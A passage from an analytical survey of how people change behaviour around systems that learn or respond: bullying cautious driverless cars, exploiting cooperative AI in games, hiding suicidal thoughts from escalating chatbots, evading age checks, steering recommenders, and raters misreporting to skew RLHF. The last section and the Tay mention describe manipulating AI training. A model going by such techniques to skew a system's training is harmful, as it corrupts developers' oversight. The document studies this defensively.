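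Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, compared Waymo's and Lyft's self-driving cars at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. For about 2,600 encounters recorded by the cars, they calculated how hard the second vehicle through would have had to brake to avoid the first. When a human driver crossed ahead, the figure averaged 0.65 m/s² for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. They conclude that drivers bullied Waymo's cars less, probably because those cars drove more like people. But human drivers who went second averaged 0.61 in Lyft's recordings and 0.53 in Waymo's, so Lyft's cars fared about as well as people did. Waymo's lower figure could also come from its cars slowing down early, whoever they meet.

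Better experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could have the same car drive in the same way with and without visible sensors. If drivers left shorter gaps only when they could see the sensors, their beliefs about the car would be the cause. Exploitation and trust are harder to tell apart, because both involve the belief that the car will brake. Trust should shorten gaps even when a driver gains nothing by it, as when following the car along an open road, whereas exploitation should occur only when the driver has something to gain and should increase when the driver is in a hurry. Rahmani and colleagues cite a study in which only drivers who trusted the technology followed automated cars more closely, which looks more like trust.

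A car's software can plan a manoeuvre without settling which of these explanations is correct, because the car should be ready to brake in every case. The cause matters more to a designer who is considering making the car less predictable or less likely to yield. Either change might discourage people from exploiting the car, but it would endanger those who left a short gap because they had good reason to think it was safe.

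### Games against cooperative machines

In nine online experiments for *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked people what they expected from a partner in an economic game, then observed how they treated that partner. Each person played once for real money, with either another person or an AI agent that cooperated about as often as people had in the same game.

In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second player can then choose 70 points for each or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Second players expected cooperation from AI partners about as often as from people (83% and 79%). But when the decision was passed to them, 75% chose the equal split with a person and only 34% did so with an AI.

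The gap was smaller in games where both players chose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, 49% of participants cooperated with people and 36% with AI. In Chicken, the game most like an encounter on the road, the rates were 69% and 56%. Participants again had nearly the same expectations of people and AI.

People took advantage of the AI when they stood to gain from it, but they did not act as though they simply wanted to beat a machine. In a fourth game, the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating too, and can get ahead of the partner only by accepting a lower score. The cooperation rate in that game was 86% with people and 80% with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

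In the last experiment, Karpus and colleagues used a new game in which the second player could take a risk to do the first a favour, with nothing extra to gain. First players then decided whether to return the favour, and 43% did so for a person but only 22% for an AI. Those who exploited the AI also reported feeling much less guilty than those who exploited a person.

These experiments measure exploitation far more directly than the road studies do, but their evidence on Chicken is mixed. When Karpus and colleagues repeated that game with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it and the effect weakened, which they attribute partly to greater caution during the pandemic. When they repeated the Trust game, people still exploited the AI, even when told that its earnings went to the institution it represented. None of the games involved a passenger whose journey would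 take longer, and Karpus and colleagues say that further studies should have a real person bear the AI's losses. Each person also played only once, so the results show how willing people are to exploit a machine at a first encounter, but not what they do after months of sharing a street with one.

### Japan and the United States

Exploitation of this kind may depend on culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play translated versions of the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared these players with 604 of the earlier American participants.

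| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. The paper concludes that exploitation is absent there. This slightly overstates the result, because people still cooperated less with the AI in the Trust game, and a larger sample might confirm a small effect. There is much better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

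The Japanese data come from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, and the original American data seem to be older. This difference in timing could explain some of the gap between the countries, though probably not in the Trust game, since Americans who played it during the pandemic still exploited the AI. A yielding rule tested in one country may work differently in another. If people behave in traffic as they do in these games, driverless cars in Tokyo might need less protection from pushy road users than those in San Francisco.

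### Waymo's change of style

Waymo has already moved away from extreme caution. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company's cars in San Francisco, which used to let everyone else go first, had begun to change lanes briskly and move off as soon as a light turned green. One man on a pedestrian crossing said a Waymo car started accelerating the moment he had passed the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

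Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

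Ludwick gave disruption to traffic as the reason, and a car stuck behind a delivery truck is not in a game of chicken with anyone, so this does not prove that Millard-Ball was right. The cars can also be more assertive without threatening anyone, by taking their turn at a junction when others have time to stop. The man on the crossing had a less comfortable experience, close to the small penalty that Camara and Fox describe, though nothing in the report suggests that Waymo intended it as a deterrent.

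The change offers a way to test the explanations for short gaps. Waymo first released its motion recordings in 2021, well before the cars became more assertive. If drivers cut in closely because they expected the cars to give way, the gaps should grow longer in newer recordings as drivers learn that this has changed.

Waymo's later safety updates cover crashes but not driving style. At the time of Bindley's article, the company had driven 100 million driverless miles and reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94% over 220 million miles up to March 2026. Because the total mileage had more than doubled, a large rise in serious crashes since the change would probably have shown up in the newer figure, but a small one might not have.

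### Pedestrian priority as a benefit

One objection is that people who step out in front of driverless cars may be making cities better. Pedestrians now give way largely out of fear, often where the law requires the car to wait. A car that reliably stops lets them use the right of way they already had. Millard-Ball himself presents slower cars as a trade for more pleasant streets, and thinks that people may switch from driving to walking and cycling. On this view, the "freezing robot" is a problem mainly for the company and its passengers.

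The objection is largely right about wasted time. In the tutoring software's terms, a car that takes twice as long to cross the city is less efficient, but if it hits nobody, the safety rule has worked. Whether pedestrians or passengers should wait is a political question, and a company that programs its cars to push through has decided it in its own favour. Delays also affect people who had no say, such as passengers on a bus behind the stopped car. A city can address this openly by installing traffic lights on some streets and giving pedestrians priority on others.

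### When the habit becomes dangerous

Pedestrians put themselves at risk if they rely on a car that cannot stop. Camara and Fox give the distance within which a collision is unavoidable as

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and μ = 0.7, the distance is about 9 metres at 30 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h. Better software can shorten the reaction time, but the braking distance remains. Someone who has learned from slow city traffic that these cars always stop may step out too late in front of a faster one, or on a wet road.

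So far this danger has not cancelled out the benefit. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Its comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they include those in which a pedestrian took a chance. But driverless cars are still a minority on most streets, and pedestrians' habits may change as the cars become more common.

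People could also carry the habit over to human drivers. Suppose that human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 200, driverless cars always stop, and a pedestrian can't tell which kind is coming. When every car has a human driver, the risk is five times the limit in the crossing game, so the pedestrian waits and nobody gets hurt. Once fewer than about a fifth of the cars have human drivers, the average risk falls below the limit and the pedestrian crosses. If the share is a tenth, a human driver hits the pedestrian once in every 2,000 crossings, so more people are injured than before the driverless cars arrived.

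None of the road studies described here measured this effect, and Waymo's crash figures would not show it, because the car that hits the pedestrian is not a Waymo. To look for it, researchers would have to compare how often human drivers hit pedestrians in districts with many driverless cars and in similar districts with few. Making driverless cars easy to recognise would help pedestrians tell when it is safe to cross, but it would also help anyone who wants to take advantage of the cars. Drivers in the Dutch field test cut in most closely on recognisable cars.

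## Crisis detection, age checks and warnings that people know about

A driverless car can detect pedestrians without their cooperation, but a chatbot can usually detect that someone is in danger only if that person chooses to say so. If people know that the chatbot may pass their case to someone who can step in, such as a relative or the police, some will keep quiet.

### The disclosure problem

A person will tell an assistant about a danger if the help they expect outweighs what they fear will follow:

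b > qc

Here b is the value of talking to the assistant, q is the user's estimate of the chance of escalation, and c is how bad the user thinks escalation would be. Suppose b is 1 and c is 3. A user who puts the chance at 20% expects a harm of 0.6, which is less than b, and will disclose. At 80% the expected harm is 2.4, which is more than b, so the same user will say nothing.

In an invented example, 100 people are at risk, and 90 of them disclose it when the assistant escalates 20% of disclosures, so 18 get outside help. If raising the rate to 80% cuts the number who disclose to 40, the assistant gets outside help to 32 people, and 60 tell no one. A designer who treats behaviour as fixed would have expected 72 to get help. The 50% row is based on disclosure falling in a straight line between the two rates.

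| Share of disclosures escalated | People who disclose | Reached by outside help | Talk only to the assistant | Tell no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 18 | 72 | 10 |
| 50% | 65 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 8 | 60 |

Escalating half of disclosures reaches as many people as escalating 80%, and 25 fewer people stay silent. The number of people reached peaks at about 34, at an escalation rate of 64%. Above that rate, a 1% relative increase in the rate reduces disclosures by more than 1%.

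### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Therapists faced this problem long before chatbots did. Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly being hospitalized against their will. They thought even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to this. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

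Everyone in that sample had concealed something, so the sample can't show how common concealment is. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites an earlier survey by the same researchers, in which 31% of clients had lied to or misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Concealment may be more common among young people. In a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and been in therapy, 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts, according to Life in Mind's summary of *Non-disclosing youth*. Fear of the consequences was only one reason. In the full results of *Non-disclosing youth*, 133 people doubted that the clinician would keep the information confidential, while 81 said that other mental health problems were interfering more with their lives and 80 expected the thoughts to pass.

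People may tell a machine more than they tell a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can fade within a day, so some of the denials may have been true. But if people are more open with an app because they expect nothing to happen, they might tell a chatbot less once it starts alerting others.

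The formula depends on the chance of escalation that people believe in, which may be far from the real one. Blanchard and Farber suspect that many clients overestimate it. Uncertainty can also keep people silent. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a study meant to inform automated safety planning, held back from a university counsellor because they did not know what she would do or what the state's reporting laws were. Secrecy protected the payment rules in the Kenyan phone experiment, but a secret escalation rule may leave people to imagine the worst. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians with military-affiliated clients said they explain in advance what would lead them to recommend hospital, and promise no surprises.

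However, people who know the threshold can also work out what to leave out. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told a therapist about the thoughts but not about intending to act on them. Explaining the rule might therefore lead more people with mild thoughts to come forward, while those in most danger still hide how serious their situation is. *When the clinician becomes the manager* argues that a patient can complete a safety plan and seem cooperative while concealing intent, so the clinician's records wrongly suggest that the patient is safe. Its main evidence is Blanchard and Farber's survey, so it adds an explanation more than new data.

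These studies all rely on people's own accounts of why they stayed silent, and none varied how often disclosure led to hospitalization. They support the direction of the change in the invented example but can't show how steeply disclosure falls.

### ChatGPT's changing rules

OpenAI has moved towards more escalation when ChatGPT users are in crisis. In early September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines, and OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* announced that the company could involve law enforcement in rare cases when under-18s were in acute distress. If OpenAI was not confident of someone's age, it would treat them as under 18.

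OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Adults whom the software places in the teenage version can prove their age through an outside firm, Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, not the ID or selfie. Even so, an adult in distress who does not want to show ID may face the teenage version's stricter rule. A teenager who fears a visit from the police has a reason to say less or to use a chatbot with fewer protections.

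In May 2026, OpenAI added a gentler form of escalation for adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact themselves. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, they send the contact a short message, without details of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging the contact to check in.

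This design lowers c, which measures how much people want to avoid escalation, because they choose who finds out and the contact learns little. People who dread any alert can leave the feature off and keep talking, but they may include those who most need someone to step in. Users can also remove their contact at any time. The warning gives people a chance to reach out first, but also a chance to take back what they said before a reviewer sees it.

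In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many people enrolled, how many alerts went out, or whether people changed what they told ChatGPT. Offering the feature to randomly chosen users first could help answer the last question.

### Age checks in Britain

Regulators have published more about how people respond to age checks. Since July 2025, British law has required online services that allow pornography to check that users are adults. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

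This total doesn't show how many children the checks stopped. On the pornography sites in the sample, an average of 65% of people who completed a check passed, but the other 35% may include adults who looked too young to pass without a second check.

The best evidence comes from Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* report on pornography services (2026), based on a study that followed 701 children aged 8 to 14 across their phones, tablets and computers between October 2025 and March 2026. Within a month, 54 of them (8%) opened a pornography site. Half of these children opened only sites with age checks, while the other half, about 4% of the panel, reached at least one site without a check and probably saw pornography there. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children were trying one site after another to find one they could enter.

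Only five of the children who visited such sites had also done so in the study's first phase, before most of the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the first phase, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other such site. In the second, he spent a total of an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one with no age check. The checks seem to have led to more exposure for this boy, but five children are too few to show how common this is.

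Averages can hide such cases. Another child spent almost 16 hours on pornography sites in a month, more than all the other children combined. Ofcom reports this child's time separately. Including it would raise the average time per visitor from 26 to 68 minutes.

Adult traffic also shifted. Ofcom compared estimated daily visitors to 58 pornography sites and found that numbers fell sharply on those that introduced age checks. Numbers on the 17 sites without checks stayed broadly stable overall, although 10 of them gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The visitors who left the checked sites did not all move to these 17. Some may have stopped looking, but others may have spread out among the roughly 20,000 pornography sites that people in Britain visit, or used technical workarounds that hid them from the count. In a separate survey, 5% of children aged 11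 to 17 said they had used one such workaround to get past an age limit in the previous six months, and the true figure may be higher.

Migration to sites without age checks also affects the regulator's figures. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, up from 41 the previous August. But the number had been falling steadily since January, because sites without checks were becoming popular enough to enter the top 100. Ofcom concludes that age checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector. One group of legal scholars warned Ofcom that users may move to sites which ignore the law, and that these may also carry pirated or illegal material.

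Enforcement can reduce the number of sites that people can use without an age check. Ofcom has opened investigations covering 88 adult sites, and 73% of them have since added checks or blocked British users. Britain now plans to keep under-16s off some social media from spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers which checks would be good enough, and *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will also have to pass one.

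### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, published the first result in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had blocked more than 300,000 further accounts by March 2026. But one child can hold several accounts and can often watch videos without one.

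eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the rule to about three months after it began.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
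| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, but use fell by only 4. Among the 13% of children who had lost or given up all their restricted accounts, most still used the platforms without an account, and only 3% of the sample had stopped using them altogether. In *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact*, Pandey (2026) reports that a later study of 408 adolescents found much the same, with more than 85% of under-16s still on social media.

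Most of this came from failures of enforcement, which would have happened even if no child had adapted. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said its check had got their age wrong. More than a third, however, had an account that listed them as 16 or over. If platforms start checking properly, more children will have a reason to look for ways around the checks, so the low rate of evasion so far may not last.

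The evidence of movement to other services is weaker than the evidence from Britain. The study had no comparison group, and its two surveys fell at different times of the school year. eSafety acknowledges that the changes could be ordinary fluctuation. eSafety's earlier *Log 193 Document Set* (2026) found that downloads of alternative platforms spiked quickly without a matching rise in use. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a parent who thinks the rule has dealt with the problem may stop paying attention. That fall appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

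### How much of the benefit adaptation cancels

Traffic researchers have spent half a century studying a related idea, risk compensation, which holds that people who feel better protected take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that this had cancelled out the benefit of seat belts and other safety equipment that American law required in new cars. He found that the rules had not reduced total road deaths. He also found some evidence that they had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

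The offset is the share of the expected benefit that adaptation removes. Peltzman's estimate was close to 100%, but later studies have often found much smaller offsets. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on seat-belt use across the United States. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. Other measures have been less effective. When a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, those cars had about as many accidents as the rest.

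James Hedlund (2000) reviewed this literature in *Risky Business* and suggested why the results differ. People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. A seat belt gives most drivers little reason to drive differently, but crisis escalation can meet all four conditions for someone who fears it.

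The offset may also be larger than the small ones found for seat belts, because a belt still protects a driver who has become careless, while an assistant cannot escalate a danger that nobody mentions. In the invented example, the designer expected the higher rate to reach 54 more people, but it reached only 14 more, an offset of 74%. The stricter rule still helps by that measure, but it doesn't count the 50 extra people who now tell no one.

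### Counting the people who leave

Whether the stricter rule does more good than harm depends on what happens to everyone at risk. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of serious harm if outside help reaches them, 5% if they talk only to the assistant, and 10% if they tell no one.

| Escalation rule | Harmed, among those who disclose | Harmed, among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of disclosures | 4.4% | 5.0 |
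| 80%, if behaviour had stayed the same | 2.6% | 3.3 |
| 80%, after people adapt | 2.6% | 7.0 |

The rule is worse than the one it replaced, because the total number of people harmed rises from 5 to 7. The company would still see good results in its own records, since fewer people report being in danger and the rate of harm among those who do falls to the 2.6% that the designer forecast.

The result depends heavily on how much the conversation itself lowers the risk. If talking only to the assistant leaves people at the same 10% risk as staying silent, the stricter rule is better, with 7.4 people harmed instead of 8.6. The gentler rule is better if the conversation lowers the risk by more than 1.75 percentage points. A company therefore needs to know how much its assistant helps people whose cases it never escalates. The example also assumes that people who fall silent are at no greater risk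 than the others. If they are at greater risk, the stricter rule looks even worse.

A company cannot tell from its own logs whether an escalation rule makes people hide suicidal thoughts, because the people who matter most have disappeared from those logs. The British and Australian regulators took a better approach by following the same children across many services. A similar study of chatbots could recruit people independently of any company and ask them, in confidence, about suicidal thoughts, whom they had told, and which assistants they had used or abandoned. If the share of users who hide such thoughts from an assistant rises after it adopts a new escalation rule, but does not rise among users of other assistants, the rule is probably the cause. Deaths and serious injuries matter most, but they are so rare that a study would need a very large number of people, or a link to health records,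 to detect a change.

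## Learning from people who know they are being learned from

A company's records can mislead even when nobody drops out, because people who know that a system learns from their behavior may click, rate or choose in order to teach it something.

### What a click shows

Designers of recommendation software usually assume that a person's reaction to a song or video depends only on that song or video. A "like" then means the same thing whichever algorithm picked the item. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment:

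π<sub>naive</sub>(Z<sub>t</sub>) = argmax<sub>B</sub> U(Z<sub>t</sub>, B)

Here Z<sub>t</sub> is the item shown at step t, B is a possible behaviour, such as watching to the end or pressing "like", and U is the user's enjoyment. The rule π says how the user responds to each item. A forward-looking user chooses the rule that brings the most enjoyment over all T steps:

π<sub>strategic</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π,A</sub>[U(Z<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>) + … + U(Z<sub>T</sub>, B<sub>T</sub>)]

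The average E depends on A, the algorithm as the user believes (perhaps wrongly) it works, because what the user does now affects which items come later. If T is 1, there are no later items to influence, so the two rules are the same.

Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a user, who believes that watching it will bring four more cat videos worth only 0.2 each, while skipping it will bring four varied videos worth 0.6 each. A naive user watches it. A forward-looking user compares 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 and skips a video they would have enjoyed. A depth-0 platform then records that this user dislikes cats. The platform would need a depth-2 model to interpret the skip correctly, because the user is acting on a forecast of how it will respond. This user wants the platform to learn their preferences accurately, unlike a loan applicant who inflates a score.

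The same problem affects comparisons between algorithms. If clicks rise after a platform introduces a new algorithm, users may prefer its choices, or they may like them less and be clicking more to change what it shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) treats the user as the Stackelberg leader, who commits to a pattern of engagement that the platform then learns from. In that model, and in an earlier one the paper cites, users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes. In the earlier model, this is especially true of minorities.

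### The music-player experiment

To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

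The experimenters told half the participants that the software would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the experimenters randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, told another that it would rely more on listening time, and told the third nothing new.

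People told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8. Compared with people told nothing new, the first group rated about three more songs and the second about three fewer. The listening-time group's average listening time did not change detectably. Its members seemed to stay longer on some songs and leave others sooner, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

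The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to show the software more of their tastes. The effect on ratings was larger among frequent users of music services, who presumably care more about good recommendations (4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 for the rest).

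### A wish to please the experimenter

Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, so a person who hears that likes matter may press "like" more often. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation for their results. First, each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, with no hint about which buttons to press, yet the promise of recommendations changed behaviour. Second, people changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned to them. For example, the listening-time group used the like and dislike buttons less. Third, the response to the promise varied with age, with people under 35 mainly skipping more and older people mainly rating more.

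The first reason is the strongest. The second is less convincing because someone who hears that listening time matters more can infer that the buttons matter less, and an obliging participant would act on that too. The age difference was significant only for skipping.

One result fits the forward-looking formula poorly. People who expected no recommendations had nothing to gain from steering the algorithm, so its description should have affected them less, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. Habits from real music services or a wish to help the researchers might explain this. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of planning ahead than the more striking difference between 11.7 and 6.4.

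After the experiment, participants answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so on their own platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk. Others kept several accounts, browsed privately, or avoided liking a song for fear of hearing nothing else. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its totals across ten separate sessions had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested examples, which may have led some people to say yes.

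Some people also try to shape what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. A platform that treats each click as a sign of the clicker's own taste will misread this behavior too.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may change their behaviour when a system is learning from them, even if they gain nothing by doing so. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies based on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they find unfair.

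Treiman and colleagues told some responders that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These responders rejected more unfair offers than the others did, whether or not they stood to benefit from the training. They kept rejecting more when they played again later, even though they were told that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer can't recover people's ordinary behaviour by announcing that training is over.

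An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI that they expected to meet later rejected more offers of $3 or less. The second, with about 335 people, added a group whose AI would face only other players. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves.

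Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam during each round, which the control group did not, so some of the extra fairness may come from feeling watched.

It is also unclear how far ahead these people were thinking. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues changed the game so that the AI would learn to respond to proposals, including ones that participants might make later. Someone planning to earn the most money would have accepted low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept such offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Kool suggests in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that people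 "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Knowing about the training changed what participants did, but perhaps by making fairness more prominent in their minds, with little calculation about the AI.

People can distort the training data even when they mean well. Suppose an AI proposes how to split $10 with a person, and people normally accept a $3 offer 75% of the time and always accept $5. An AI that maximises its own earnings will offer $3, because it then keeps $7 three times in four and makes $5.25 on average, compared with $5 from an equal split. If people accept only 60% of $3 offers while training the AI, offering $3 earns an average of only $4.20 in the training data, so the AI offers an equal split. The people who trained it get the fairness they wanted, but the AI has learned the wrong rate at which people normally accept $3.

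People who know an AI is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it. A developer who uses this data to predict ordinary behaviour will get it wrong, but one who wants to know how people think an AI should behave may learn more from it. People may also teach with bad intentions. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

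### Raters who exaggerate

Developers of language models ask people directly for their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When raters disagree, the method has to combine their views, and a rater who knows how it does this may be able to gain by misreporting their judgments.

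A simplified example uses scores instead of comparisons. Five raters rate from 0 to 10 how cautious an assistant should be about medical questions, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view. Their true views are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

| Scores reported | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest: 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.2 | 5 |
| The fourth rater exaggerates: 3, 4, 5, 10, 8 | 6 | 5 |
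| Everyone best-responds to averaging: 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the developer uses the average, the fourth rater can report 10 and get exactly the 6 they want. Once everyone reports strategically like this, the raters reach a Nash equilibrium in which the average is close to where it started. But the raters now look sharply divided, although most hold moderate views. If the developer uses the median (the middle score) instead, the fourth rater gains nothing by reporting 10, because their score was already above it.

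A rater who only compares pairs of answers can still exaggerate by choosing as if they held a different view. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like this. One rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their views on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

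Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two methods for learning from diverse raters can be manipulated. In one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness in ordinary pooled feedback, which behaves like a Borda count. In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. A voter can therefore hurt a strong rival of their favorite by ranking it last, whatever they really think of it.

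### What strategy-proof rules guarantee and cost

A rule for combining feedback is strategy-proof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. With such a rule, the developer doesn't need to work out how many steps ahead raters think, because honesty is a best response at every level of reasoning.

The guarantee can greatly reduce the average benefit a method achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. Collecting more data does not raise this limit. Their proof treats learning as an election and uses a classic theorem that allows only two kinds of strategy-proof rule. One always follows the same voter, which goes badly if everyone else disagrees with that person, and the other always chooses between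 the same two options, which goes badly if both are nearly worthless.

The median escapes this result because the caution example has a special structure: there is a single scale, and each rater likes the outcome less the further it is from their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is then roughly proportional to

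κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The loss in average benefit has a limit of its own, roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), multiplied by constants. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term level.

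The method also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. That fails in the example of brevity and warmth, where more of one means less of the other. Many safety choices probably involve similar trade-offs, such as between detailed medical advice and a low risk of misuse.

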